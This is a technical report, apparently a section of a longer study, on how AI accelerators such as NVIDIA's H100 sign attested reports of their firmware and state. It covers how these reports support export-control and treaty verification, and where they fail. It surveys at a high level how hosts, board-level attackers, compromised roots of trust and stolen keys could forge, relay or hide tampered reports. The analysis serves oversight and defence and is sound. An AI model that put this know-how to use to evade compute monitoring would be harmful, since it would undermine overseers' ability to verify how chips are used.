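# Signs of tampering in the attested reports of AI accelerators

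## How a chip reports on its own state

In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its own state for a distant party to check. The devices here are AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centers house in servers, often eight to a machine. A chip's state is mainly its firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages the chip) and its configuration.

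Attestation exists because people who want to know a chip's state, such as customers who rent a GPU in another company's data center, usually cannot inspect the machine. They can query software on the server, but the company that runs the server controls what that software reports. With attestation, the chip reports its own state and signs the report with a key that the server's software cannot read.

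The host is the server that contains the accelerator, including the server's operating system and drivers. The verifier is the party or service that checks what the chip sends and decides whether to accept it. The attested report is the statement that the chip signs, as opposed to data that software on the host merely passes on. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that measures firmware and signs reports. Nobody checks the root of trust itself; the procedure assumes that it measures and reports accurately.

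### One round of attestation on an H100

The running example is the H100, a data-center GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Its attestation is part of GPU confidential computing, a feature that lets a customer run AI work on a rented machine without exposing the data to the machine's owner. NVIDIA publishes overviews of the feature but leaves many technical details undefined. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed a good part of these details by instrumenting the open-source portions of NVIDIA's driver, intercepting the traffic between software and chip, and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Most of the steps below come from their reconstruction.

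During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key, called the device identity key, into each chip's fuses, which are bits that can be set once and never cleared. Each time the chip starts, it has to load firmware, much of which comes from the host. NVIDIA bundles this firmware with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory for the chip to fetch. A security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece before letting it run, and that piece checks the next. This process, called secure boot, keeps unsigned firmware off the chip but gives a remote party no evidence of the chip's state.

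To report its state, the chip takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, a short string computed from the contents that changes if even one bit of them changes. The chip combines its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. If that part of the firmware changes, the attestation key changes too.

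A round of attestation starts with a nonce, a fresh random number that the verifier picks and sends with its request. The chip includes the nonce in the report it signs. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the published list of results that NVIDIA's verifiers return, includes a check that the number in the report matches the number sent. Without this check, a clean report from last month would pass for one made today. Because the verifier knows when it picked the nonce, it also knows the earliest time the report could have been made.

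A signature is useful only if the key that made it belongs to a real NVIDIA chip, which a chain of five certificates is meant to establish. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or organization. The GPU supplies two of the five. The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key, and the device identity certificate contains the public half of the key that signed the attestation certificate. The driver supplies the other three, which cover NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the chip model and NVIDIA's root authority.

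The verifier gets its certificates from a driver that might be compromised, so it discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own stored copy instead. A forged chain can't be traced to that copy. The verifier then verifies each signature up the chain and queries an NVIDIA status service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

In the order that Gu and colleagues observed, the verifier only now fetches the attested report and checks its signature against the attestation certificate. It also checks that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, which ties the signing key to the firmware.

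The verifier has now confirmed that the hashes came from a genuine chip. To check them for signs of tampering, it needs the reference values, which are the measurements that NVIDIA says an unaltered chip should give. NVIDIA publishes these in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. (The driver probably has its own file because so much of the GPU's firmware ships with it.) The verifier reads the two version numbers from the report and downloads the matching files. On one of the study's test setups, the versions were 550.54.15 for the driver and 96.00.61.00.01 for the VBIOS. Each file has its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way, again with a local copy of the root.

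The verifier reads the version stated in the report, then looks up the values for that version. A match therefore shows that the chip runs a genuine copy of that release, but the release may be an old one with known security holes.

The verifier compiles a list of allowed values from the two files and compares each measurement in the report with that list. If even one measurement doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If every check succeeds, the verifier returns a positive result, and the customer can switch the GPU into its ready state and start work.

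It is unclear which part of the chip signs the report. An NVIDIA conference talk attributed attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while NVIDIA's patents attribute it to a different unit, the Secure Processor. Gu and colleagues could not determine from outside which is correct, but they note that it makes no difference to security as long as both units are inside the trusted boundary. The term "root of trust" can cover both here.

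NVIDIA designed its attestation for customers who want an accurate report. The verifier runs either inside the customer's own protected virtual machine on the server or at NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The design therefore treats the host as hostile. Its threat model covers an adversary who runs the host's operating system, reflashes the VBIOS, or unplugs the GPU and plugs it in again. It excludes adversaries who open the chip package and probe the circuits inside. The design also doesn't guarantee that a report will arrive, because whoever controls the host can always cut the connection. A customer who stops receiving reports can switch to another provider, but a government overseer doesn't have that option and may find that nobody at the site wants the report to get through.

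### What the signed report contains

The report has two parts. The first contains 64 measurement records, each with a code for the type of measurement, a size field and a hash. The second contains metadata that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier turns both parts into a list of claims, which are short labelled results such as "true" or "fail". Customers and overseers normally see only these claims.

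Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's list has six claims about the result as a whole and 31 about the individual GPU. Most of the 31 describe the verifier's checks rather than the chip. They record whether the verifier fetched each manifest, whether the file had the right format, whether its signature was valid and whether its version matched the GPU's. For each of the three certificate chains (the report's own and one for each manifest), the claims give an expiry date, a status of valid, expired, invalid or revoked, and a reason if NVIDIA has revoked something. A few others identify the device by hardware model, unique identifier, driver version and VBIOS version.

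The remaining three claims bear directly on tampering. "measres" gives the result of comparing the measurements with the reference values, as success or fail. "secboot" gives the status of secure boot. "dbgstat" records whether the GPU's debug facilities are on, which engineers use to look inside a chip and change what it does. The list does not show how the verifier derives the last two from the report.

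Under version 1.0 of the claims list, NVIDIA's remote verifier also returned the positions of the records that failed to match, along with the measured and expected values. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 have no such claim. Anyone with the raw report can redo the comparison to find the positions, but an overseer who receives only the claims learns that something differs but not what.

The list lacks several things that an investigator would want. It has no counter that numbers the reports, so the claims would not show that one is missing. It has no count of chip resets and no clock reading; the only dates are the expiry dates of certificates. It also has no telemetry, the running readings of power, temperature, utilization and errors from which someone might judge what the chip has been doing. However, the list describes only the verifier's output, and the raw version block could hold a field that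 the verifier drops. Gu and colleagues describe that block only as identifying driver and firmware.

### Signed data and host-reported data

Data-center operators continuously monitor the power draw and temperature of their GPUs. But these readings reach the outside world through software on the host, and the chip doesn't sign them, so whoever controls the host can alter or withhold them. A later section covers how far such readings can still be trusted.

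The table groups the signals of possible tampering by their current source. The last column is an inference from what is missing from the claims list, and the exact parts would depend on the chip's design.

| Signal | Source today | What a signed version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware or configuration that does not match | Signed (measurement records) | Nothing new |
| Outdated firmware | Signed (driver and VBIOS versions) | Nothing new |
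| Debug or secure-boot status | In the verifier's claims on the signed report | Nothing new |
| Gaps in the sequence of reports | The verifier's own log | A counter in the chip that can only go up and survives a loss of power |
| Resets and crashes | Host only | A reset count kept by the root of trust |
| Clock errors | Clocks of the host and the verifier | A clock that the root of trust can read and the host cannot set |
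| Power, temperature, utilization | Host only | Firmware that signs readings, and sensors that the root of trust can read directly |

The upper rows describe the chip at the time of the query. An overseer depends almost entirely on the host for the lower rows, which describe what has happened to the chip over time.

Confidential computing protects a customer's work from the host's owner, but it also hides most of the GPU's inner state from anyone who looks through the host. Normally, the host can read the GPU's control and status registers through a 16-megabyte memory window. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. With the mode off, 7.94 percent of the fields returned a value and most of the others returned an error code. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, 0.19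 percent returned an error code, and only 1,042 fields (0.02 percent) still returned a value. NVIDIA does not publish the register specifications, so outsiders cannot say what most of those 1,042 fields contain or whether any of them would help an overseer.

### Fleet Intelligence

A single check at the start of a rental establishes little about a chip that will run for years. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a working system that repeats the check across many chips and sites. NVIDIA presents it as a monitoring service for people who own or operate large numbers of data-center GPUs and want to catch overheating, faulty parts and misconfigured drivers.

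The owner installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each server. The agent streams data on utilization, temperature, power, errors and network link health to NVIDIA's cloud service. It also asks the GPU for signed measurements and forwards them to the Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with the manifests and returns a pass or a fail. These integrity checks run daily or on demand, so the signed evidence amounts to one verdict per GPU per day unless someone requests more. Between checks, the service relies on what the agent reports.

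NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a dashboard that shows the integrity check under a tab named Status and graphs of utilization, temperature and power under another named Telemetry. The service keeps data for 365 days by default. The guide describes no step that would bind a given power curve to a given signed check. Because both pass through the same agent, a user could easily assume that the signature also covers the graphs.

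The chip generation matters a good deal here. Fleet Intelligence supports three generations, Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, but NVIDIA offers attestation through the service only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 is a Hopper chip. It can attest, as the walk-through above shows, yet an H100 enrolled in Fleet Intelligence contributes telemetry and no signed check. (NVIDIA's documentation is not quite in step with itself on this point. The claims list still describes its architecture check as a test for Hopper or its predecessor, Ampere.)

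Other features show that NVIDIA built the service for the machines' owner. The owner assigns each machine to a "compute zone" that stands for a location, and can mute alerts, but only for the entire fleet at once. These features are sensible conveniences for an owner who wants to find failing hardware, but they are less reassuring if the owner is under suspicion.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling and the diversion of chips to prohibited destinations. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, mostly to AI developers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the service had been largely opt-in until then. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Its stated purpose is to let customers verify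 the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls.

A signed report can establish a chip's identity well, but NVIDIA's claims list contains nothing about where the chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service judges location from server telemetry and from communications latency, the time that messages take to travel. A quick reply limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. NVIDIA will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that the hardware is still there, which suggests that it does not consider the software sufficient.

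Operators have a commercial reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) cites Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a hub in Malaysia. He said the company will adopt the tool if that helps its customers get approval to buy GPUs.

### Why governments want such reports

The immediate reason is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a license can only govern where a chip goes on the day of the sale, not where it is a year later. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged before a Senate committee in early December 2026 that computers with NVIDIA chips are being smuggled into China. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country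 without moving any hardware. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules against this, which among other things require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Inspectors cannot visit every server in these data centers, and they would need to visit fewer if each chip identified itself with its own signature.

A more distant reason is that attested reports could in principle supply some of the evidence needed to verify an agreement between two states to limit the training of very large AI models. Each state would want evidence that the other was keeping to the limit, and neither would welcome foreign inspectors in its data centers. An export official mostly wants to know which chip this is and where it is, whereas a party to such an agreement would want to know what the chip has been computing, and today only the host reports the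 data that bear on that question. A foreign government might also be less willing than a US agency to rely on NVIDIA, which makes the device keys, publishes the reference values, answers the queries about revoked certificates and often runs the verifier as well.

The main US bill is the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year from the Act becoming law to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. As of December 4, 2026, the Act was not yet law, but Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The Act would not necessarily require attestation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and counts periodic on-site audits. The mechanism must enable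 reliable verification that nobody has illegally diverted the chip. A chip at its approved address could meet that requirement while running altered firmware.

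## What makes a report anomalous, and who could hide it

An attested report is anomalous when it conflicts with something the verifier has independent reason to expect. "Independent" means the expectation comes neither from the report itself nor from anyone who would gain by deceiving the verifier. For example, if a data center's owner announces that a chip will send an unusual measurement tomorrow, and it does, the verifier learns almost nothing from the match.

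Much of the vocabulary for such checks comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Its RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), divides a device into a target environment, whose state matters, and an attesting environment, which measures the target and signs the report. Outside the device, an endorser vouches for its ability to report accurately, a reference value provider supplies the expected measurements, and a relying party acts on the verifier's result. For the H100, NVIDIA is both endorser and reference value provider, and an overseer would be the relying party. An overseer who wants expected measurements that don't come from NVIDIA therefore needs another source.

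### Four kinds of conflict

A report can conflict with a reference value, for example when a firmware hash is missing from the manufacturer's list. NVIDIA's "measres" claim records the result of this comparison. The verifier doesn't need earlier reports or reports from other chips, but it can only check values that have a published reference.

A report can also conflict with the same chip's earlier reports. Suppose a GPU reports driver version 570.86.15 in March and 550.54.15 in April. Both are genuine releases, so each report can pass on its own. Only a verifier that kept the March report can detect the change to an older version.

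A verifier can also compare a chip's report with those of similar chips. If seven GPUs in a server report one VBIOS version and the eighth reports a different one, the difference needs an explanation, even if the verifier doesn't know which version the operator meant to install. This comparison won't reveal tampering if someone altered all eight in the same way.

Finally, a report can conflict with a fact measured outside the chip, such as the reading on a building's electricity meter or an inspector's count of the machines. The verifier can also use its own clock. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a GPU a calculation built from a fresh random number and timing the answer. One version uses large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in AI work. The answer should arrive late if the GPU is busy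 with undeclared work or if a weaker chip has replaced it. The method is meant to be useful even if neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted, but the paper describes the results as heuristic indicators of use, not proof.

### Faults, violations and proof

A fault is a defect in hardware or software, such as a failing memory cell. Faults can cause anomalies without anyone intending them, but some leave the report unchanged.

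A report violates policy when it breaks a rule about what the verifier will accept. The verifier's owner sets these rules, which Birkholz and colleagues call an appraisal policy. A chip that has always accurately reported the same two-year-old firmware may break a rule against old firmware, although nothing in its report is surprising. An unexplained switch between two approved firmware versions is an anomaly, but it may not break any rule.

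Proof of tampering requires evidence that someone altered the chip on purpose. A report contains hashes and version numbers, which can't show intent, so proof will usually require examining the chip or tracing who handled it. An anomaly is a reason to start that work. The rate of false alarms, covered in a later section, determines how often the work would be wasted.

### The argument that tampering will show

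The case for relying on attested reports has four premises:

1. Tampering changes some state of the chip.
2. The report covers that state.
3. The part of the chip that measures and signs is beyond the attacker's control.
4. The verifier knows what an unaltered chip should report.

If all four hold, the report from a tampered chip will conflict with what the verifier expects.

Tampering may not change any state, because an attacker may only need to read data. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access to extract a signing key from Intel server processors while the machines still had Intel's fully trusted status. Fault injection, which disturbs a chip's power, clock or circuits to cause an error the attacker can use, may also be over in an instant and leave nothing to measure. Physical side effects sometimes remain, but attackers can reduce them. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester,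 Gloor and colleagues (2026) note that earlier devices for attacking server memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice, whereas their own device runs at full speed. Both teams attacked central processors, whose memory sits in separate modules. An H100's memory is inside the chip package, and Gu and colleagues warn that opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. It is much safer to assume that tampering changes some state when it makes lasting changes to firmware, because these alter the firmware's hash.

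A change in the device's state may not appear in the report. The H100 measures firmware and configuration, so a rewired power supply could leave every hash unchanged. A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may have generated the signed values long before, for instance when it started. In the layered designs they describe, each stage of start-up measures the next one before launching it, so the measurement would not include a later change in working memory.

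We can only assume that the attacker does not control the part that measures and signs. Birkholz and colleagues explain that someone has to vouch for a root of trust because the device produces no evidence about it. Manufacturers do this, but they limit what they promise. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package, and Intel (2025) responded to Chuang and colleagues by repeating that such physical attacks are out of scope. This limit is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its building, but it is poorly suited to an overseer who suspects the company itself.

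The last premise, that the verifier knows what to expect, is strongest for firmware, because the manufacturer publishes the reference values. Even so, an attacker who can change those values or the appraisal policy can make an altered chip pass, and a backdoor in an official release would match the published values. Power and utilization have no published values. The expected readings depend on the chip's workload, which the verifier usually learns from the operator. If the operator is the suspect, the verifier needs an independent way to check the declared workload.

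### Three thought experiments

Suppose that a chip measures its firmware only while loading it, and that someone alters the running code an hour later. Every subsequent report still has a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the right hashes. An anomaly, as defined above, is a feature of the evidence, so these reports contain none even though the chip is compromised. A clean record therefore cannot show that a chip is uncompromised. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a device's state can change immediately after it reports, and aim only to keep the interval acceptably short. More frequent requests shorten it only if each request triggers a new measurement. If the chip merely signs stored hashes, every request returns the same hashes, and the verifier would have to make the chip restart or look for a conflict with something outside it, such as a late answer to a timed calculation.

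Suppose a technician honestly repairs a chip and the repair changes a value that the chip measures, as memory repair can (the next section covers this). The reports then fail even though nobody has tampered with anything. The anomaly is real, because the verifier had good reason to expect the old value, and it disappears once the verifier learns of the repair from a source it can trust. A service record from the manufacturer is better evidence than the operator's word, because the operator could describe any alteration as a repair.

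In the third case, a laboratory takes one chip apart, learns how to defeat its protections, and never returns it to service. The overseer sees at most that the chip's reports have stopped, as they would if it had broken. The four premises may all have been true of that chip while it was in service. The danger is to the other chips, because the laboratory's client can now use what the laboratory learned on them.

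Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that physical attacks do not scale, because probing or editing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state. That seems right for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but it does not apply when the result can be copied. Chuang and colleagues could use the key from a single processor to sign false reports on any other machine. An overseer therefore has reason to ask what happened to every chip that leaves service, including those whose last report showed nothing wrong.

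### Four attackers

The table sorts attackers by what they can reach, and gives the premise that each one mainly breaks.

| Attacker | Access | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Host-level attacker | The server, its software and its network link, but not the chip | The report covers the altered state |
| Board-level attacker | The same, plus the chip's power, clock and wiring | Tampering changes some state |
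| Root-of-trust attacker | The behavior of the part that measures and signs | That part is beyond the attacker's control |
| Key holder | A copy of a valid attestation key, with or without a chip | That part is beyond the attacker's control, because it is no longer the only one that can sign |

A host-level attacker controls everything that the chip doesn't sign. According to Monfared and colleagues, a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. The host may also be able to present a genuine report from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client could check a genuine server but still send its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying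 the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Chuang and colleagues first defeated the attestation of the central processor, then passed off an NVIDIA GPU's report from another computer as their own. The signature shows which chip made the report but not which machine the chip is in, so the verifier needs separate evidence of that.

NVIDIA's threat model includes a board-level attacker who intercepts and alters traffic between the host and the GPU, but Monfared and colleagues point out that it excludes advanced physical attacks. A board-level attacker who causes a brief error may leave no changed state behind. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that disturbing the power supply can also make a chip without suitable protection accept firmware it should reject. The altered firmware still has a different hash, so passing secure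 boot does not guarantee passing attestation. To hide the change, the attacker must also corrupt the measurement. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that brief physical access to a server was enough to make a genuine Intel processor sign a false measurement.

An attacker who controls the chip's root of trust can make it report the values the verifier expects, which NVIDIA publishes in its manifests. Only evidence from outside the chip remains fully reliable against this attacker. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging to be the more serious danger from states. Such a backdoor would be in every chip of a production run, so comparing those chips with one another would not reveal it.

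Birkholz and colleagues note that some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in, so someone could steal a key at the factory without ever touching the chip. A key stolen from an NVIDIA chip would be of limited use because each chip has its own identity. Someone who used one key to cover for a thousand GPUs would be sending a thousand reports that appeared to come from the same chip. NVIDIA could also revoke the certificate once it learned of the theft.

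Access to the chip does not let any of the four break the assumption that the verifier knows what to expect. That assumption fails when someone corrupts the verifier's sources or when the verifier has only the operator's word for what to expect.

Ansari ranks adversaries by resources and expects commercial companies to rely mostly on software and logic flaws, with physical attacks starting at the level of well-funded non-state groups. But a data center's owner already has physical access to the machines, whatever its resources. Chuang and colleagues built their attack equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Based on the evidence from central processors, at least, an overseer should assume that an ordinary company could carry out a board-level attack if it wanted to.

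All of this concerns attackers who want to stay hidden. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who can be deterred by the prospect of discovery, from overt ones, who don't mind being caught and could be stopped only by a chip that disables itself. For verification, they consider it enough that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected, which is a much easier standard than catching every altered chip. If each altered chip had just a 1 percent chance of producing an anomaly that investigators traced to tampering, and the chances were independent, someone who altered 500 chips would have a 99.3 percent chance of being caught at least once. That independence is doubtful, because a method that hides the alteration on one chip will probably hide it on the others.

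## Firmware measurements that do not match

A firmware hash that differs from its reference value is the most direct sign of tampering that today's attested reports can contain. The usefulness of the comparison depends on which code the chip hashes and when.

### Measured boot

A chip can check its firmware in two ways as it starts. Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and stores the hash. Measured boot doesn't block any firmware, but a verifier can later use the stored hashes to decide whether the chip ran acceptable code.

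The H100 checks the firmware's signature and also records its hash, so the record should still contain the hash of unsigned code that gets past the signature check, or of an old release that is correctly signed.

Firmware could report a false hash of itself, so the stage that runs before it has to compute the hash. This chain of hashes starts with the boot ROM, the fixed code that runs first and that nothing measures. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives the example of the ConnectX-7 network card, which has a separate hash for each of four levels of start-up firmware. If someone altered only the third level, that level's hash would change.

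### How one changed byte changes the signing key

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input into 256 bits. Its hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. Changing one bit in a firmware file of several megabytes changes its hash just as much. A verifier can therefore detect the smallest change but cannot judge its size or purpose from the hash, because correcting a spelling mistake alters the hash as much as adding a backdoor does.

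The hashes would be of little use if altered firmware could fill in the expected values, and firmware that helps produce the report might be able to do so. Chip designers guard against this by making the signing key depend on the firmware.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a specification from an industry standards body, sets out a common way to do this, known as DICE. The device has a secret of its own, usually in fuses. After each reset, a small engine in the root of trust hashes the first firmware that will run and combines the hash with the secret:

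derived secret = H(device secret ‖ H(first firmware))

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The engine then blocks access to the device secret and starts the firmware, which receives only the derived secret. The specification also allows a keyed hash in place of the outer H, which protects the device secret better. With either method, nobody can feasibly recover the device secret from the derived secret.

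Changing one byte of the first firmware changes the inner hash, and therefore the derived secret and any key that the chip makes from it. The altered firmware can't compute the old key because that requires the device secret, which is no longer accessible when the firmware runs. Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes how phones repeat this step along the whole chain. Each stage's secret is an input to the next, so a changed image alters its own secret and every later one.

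The H100 derives its attestation key in a similar way. Altered early firmware could write the expected hashes into the report, but it could not sign them with the original firmware's key.

The verifier may then detect the alteration outside the comparison with reference values. If the chip still presents its old certificate, the signature on the report fails. If it presents a new certificate, the firmware identifier in that certificate describes the altered code and conflicts with a report that lists the original. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools lists separate errors for a bad signature, a mismatched firmware identifier and a mismatched measurement. The guide gives corrupted data as one possible reason for a bad signature, so an overseer who counts only mismatched measurements could record a case of altered firmware as corrupted data.

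A new key is not suspicious in itself, because a security patch to the early firmware also produces one. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers decide how often that happens.

### What the GPU measures as it starts

NVIDIA has not published a full account of how the H100 starts up, but three sources fit together fairly well: Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, and an NVIDIA engineer's answers in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*.

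1. On boards that have one, an external security chip starts first. It controls the flash memory on the card and authenticates the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP).
2. The FSP starts from its own boot ROM, which authenticates the same firmware again.
3. The driver on the host waits until the FSP is ready. It then sends the location of the next piece of firmware in the host's memory, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
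4. The FSP copies that firmware, checks the signature and runs it on the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU.
5. This firmware copies a larger program, the resource manager, into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.

The host supplies both the public key and the signature in step 3. The check is therefore useful only if the FSP also confirms that the key is NVIDIA's, which it presumably does.

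The same NVIDIA engineer wrote that a protected partition of the GPU System Processor signs the attestation messages. Gu and colleagues had found two other accounts of which unit signs. They consider the question immaterial to security, but it is somewhat relevant to mismatches. If the engineer is right, the host supplies the signing code at every start, and the verifier relies heavily on the earlier stages having measured that code and derived the key correctly.

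In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer described compiling a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. The developer had assumed that the "driver" manifest contained hashes of this code, but the check against the manifests still passed with the modified driver loaded.

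According to the reply, the GPU's signed measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, which runs on the CPU. The "driver" manifest therefore describes firmware that ships with the driver, and a match with it is no evidence about the driver itself.

In a confidential-computing setup, the central processor's attestation is supposed to cover what the GPU's report does not. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote party checking the GPU's report together with an Intel processor's signed measurement of the customer's virtual machine. The developer in the forum thread similarly concluded that the processor's attestation would have to include the kernel driver.

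This works for a customer, who knows which driver belongs in the virtual machine. For an overseer, the operator builds the virtual machine and chooses the driver, so the overseer would need an independent list of acceptable drivers. The evidence would also come from a type of processor whose signing key Chuang and colleagues extracted.

An altered driver can't forge the GPU's signature, but it does handle the requests for reports. Telemetry that reaches the outside world through the host is no better protected than the driver. The GPU's measurements also leave out the programs customers run, so a GPU whose firmware hashes all match may still be training a model its owner has promised not to train.

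### Changes after start-up

A chip that hashes its code only while loading it will miss later changes. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) calls this weakness by its usual name, the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

Hashing the code afresh for every report would narrow the gap but not close it. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes malware that erases itself after doing its job, so it could be gone before the next request. It is unclear how much, if anything, the H100 hashes afresh. NVIDIA calls the values in the report "runtime measurements", but the term distinguishes them from the reference values and doesn't establish when the chip took them.

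To address this problem, NVIDIA uses hardware mechanisms that prevent anyone from modifying the firmware after it loads, until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). If these mechanisms work, a boot-time hash stays accurate until that reset, and the gap between check and use matters little for the firmware's code.

There are two reasons not to rely on this completely. First, even when code is locked, attackers can exploit a bug to corrupt the data a program works on, or make it run pieces of its code in an order its developers never intended, and the hash stays the same. Second, NVIDIA's white paper places sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, so its assurance may not extend to an attacker who can disturb the chip's circuits.

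*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* proposes a remedy called RATA for the simple processors in sensors and similar devices. Hardware monitors the memory that contains the program and, whenever anything writes to it, stores the time in a protected area. The device includes that time in its signed report, and the verifier compares it with the time of the last authorized update. If malware had been installed and then erased, the stored time would still be later than the update. A second version, for devices without a clock, relies on the verifier's record of when it sent each request.

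RATA would need adapting for a GPU, which is far more complicated than a sensor. But a signed "last modified" value would let outsiders check NVIDIA's lock instead of trusting it, since no unexplained write should appear after loading. NVIDIA's current claims list does not include such a value.

### Mismatches after a memory repair

In at least one documented case, the manufacturer itself caused mismatches. Certain Hopper GPUs have a memory repair mechanism. If diagnostics find a faulty memory channel, the mechanism sets fuses that permanently switch the channel off, so the GPU keeps working and its owner doesn't have to send it back.

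Because the GPU measures its fuses, the repair changed the report. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers before version 550.127.05 did not recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation failed with an error about mismatched measurements. The advisory lists five affected versions: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. The range in its title ends at 550.90.12, so the list is the better guide. Gu and colleagues used one of these versions, 550.54.15, in their tests. NVIDIA recommends upgrading and stresses that the failures are not a security vulnerability.

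The advisory does not explain how the newer drivers solve the problem. NVIDIA may have added the values of repaired chips to the manifests, in which case the raw report would still show an overseer that a chip's fuses had changed. Or it may have stopped including the affected fuses in the hash, in which case the overseer could no longer see a change to them, whoever made it.

NVIDIA also suggests that users show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the cause is a known hardware change and not a breach. The advisory alone can't confirm this, because someone who had altered an H100 running an affected driver could cite it too. As with any claimed repair, an overseer would want a service record from NVIDIA for that specific GPU, dated before the first failure.

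Passing the check after a driver upgrade does not prove that memory repair caused the original mismatch. Someone may have altered the driver-loaded firmware, and the upgrade may have replaced it with a clean copy. An overseer should save the failed report before anyone upgrades, including the position of the mismatch and the value the chip reported.

### The mismatch at index 9

A second case is harder to explain. The user lripoll96 reported it in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, issue 132 in nvtrust, NVIDIA's public GitHub repository for attestation code. The user was renting an H100 from Google Cloud, inside a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor.

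The measurement at index 9 repeatedly failed to match after the virtual machine rebooted, whether the user or Google initiated the reboot. Only a full stop and start fixed the mismatch. The issue's summary gives this remedy but no cause. The problem had come up earlier in issue 90, where another participant suggested opening a separate issue.

Memory repair is an unlikely explanation for a failure that disappears after a restart. A blown fuse cannot be cleared, so a repaired chip that fails under a given driver should keep failing until the driver changes.

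Two ordinary explanations fit the pattern better, though both are only inferences. Rebooting a virtual machine may not fully reset the GPU, so a leftover setting could affect the measurements until a full stop clears it. Or the measurements may have come from more than one GPU, one of which failed while another passed. A cloud company can move a stopped machine to different hardware when it starts again, especially if it is a Spot instance like this one, which runs on spare capacity.

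The reports themselves could separate these explanations, because NVIDIA includes a unique identifier for each GPU among its claims. If the identifier stayed the same through the passes and failures, one chip's measured state was changing. If it changed, the user should look for a difference between the chips. Tampering would be an odd explanation for a fault that returns with reboots and disappears when the customer stops the machine, but the pattern alone can't exclude it. (The section on resets and crashes covers reboot patterns more generally.)

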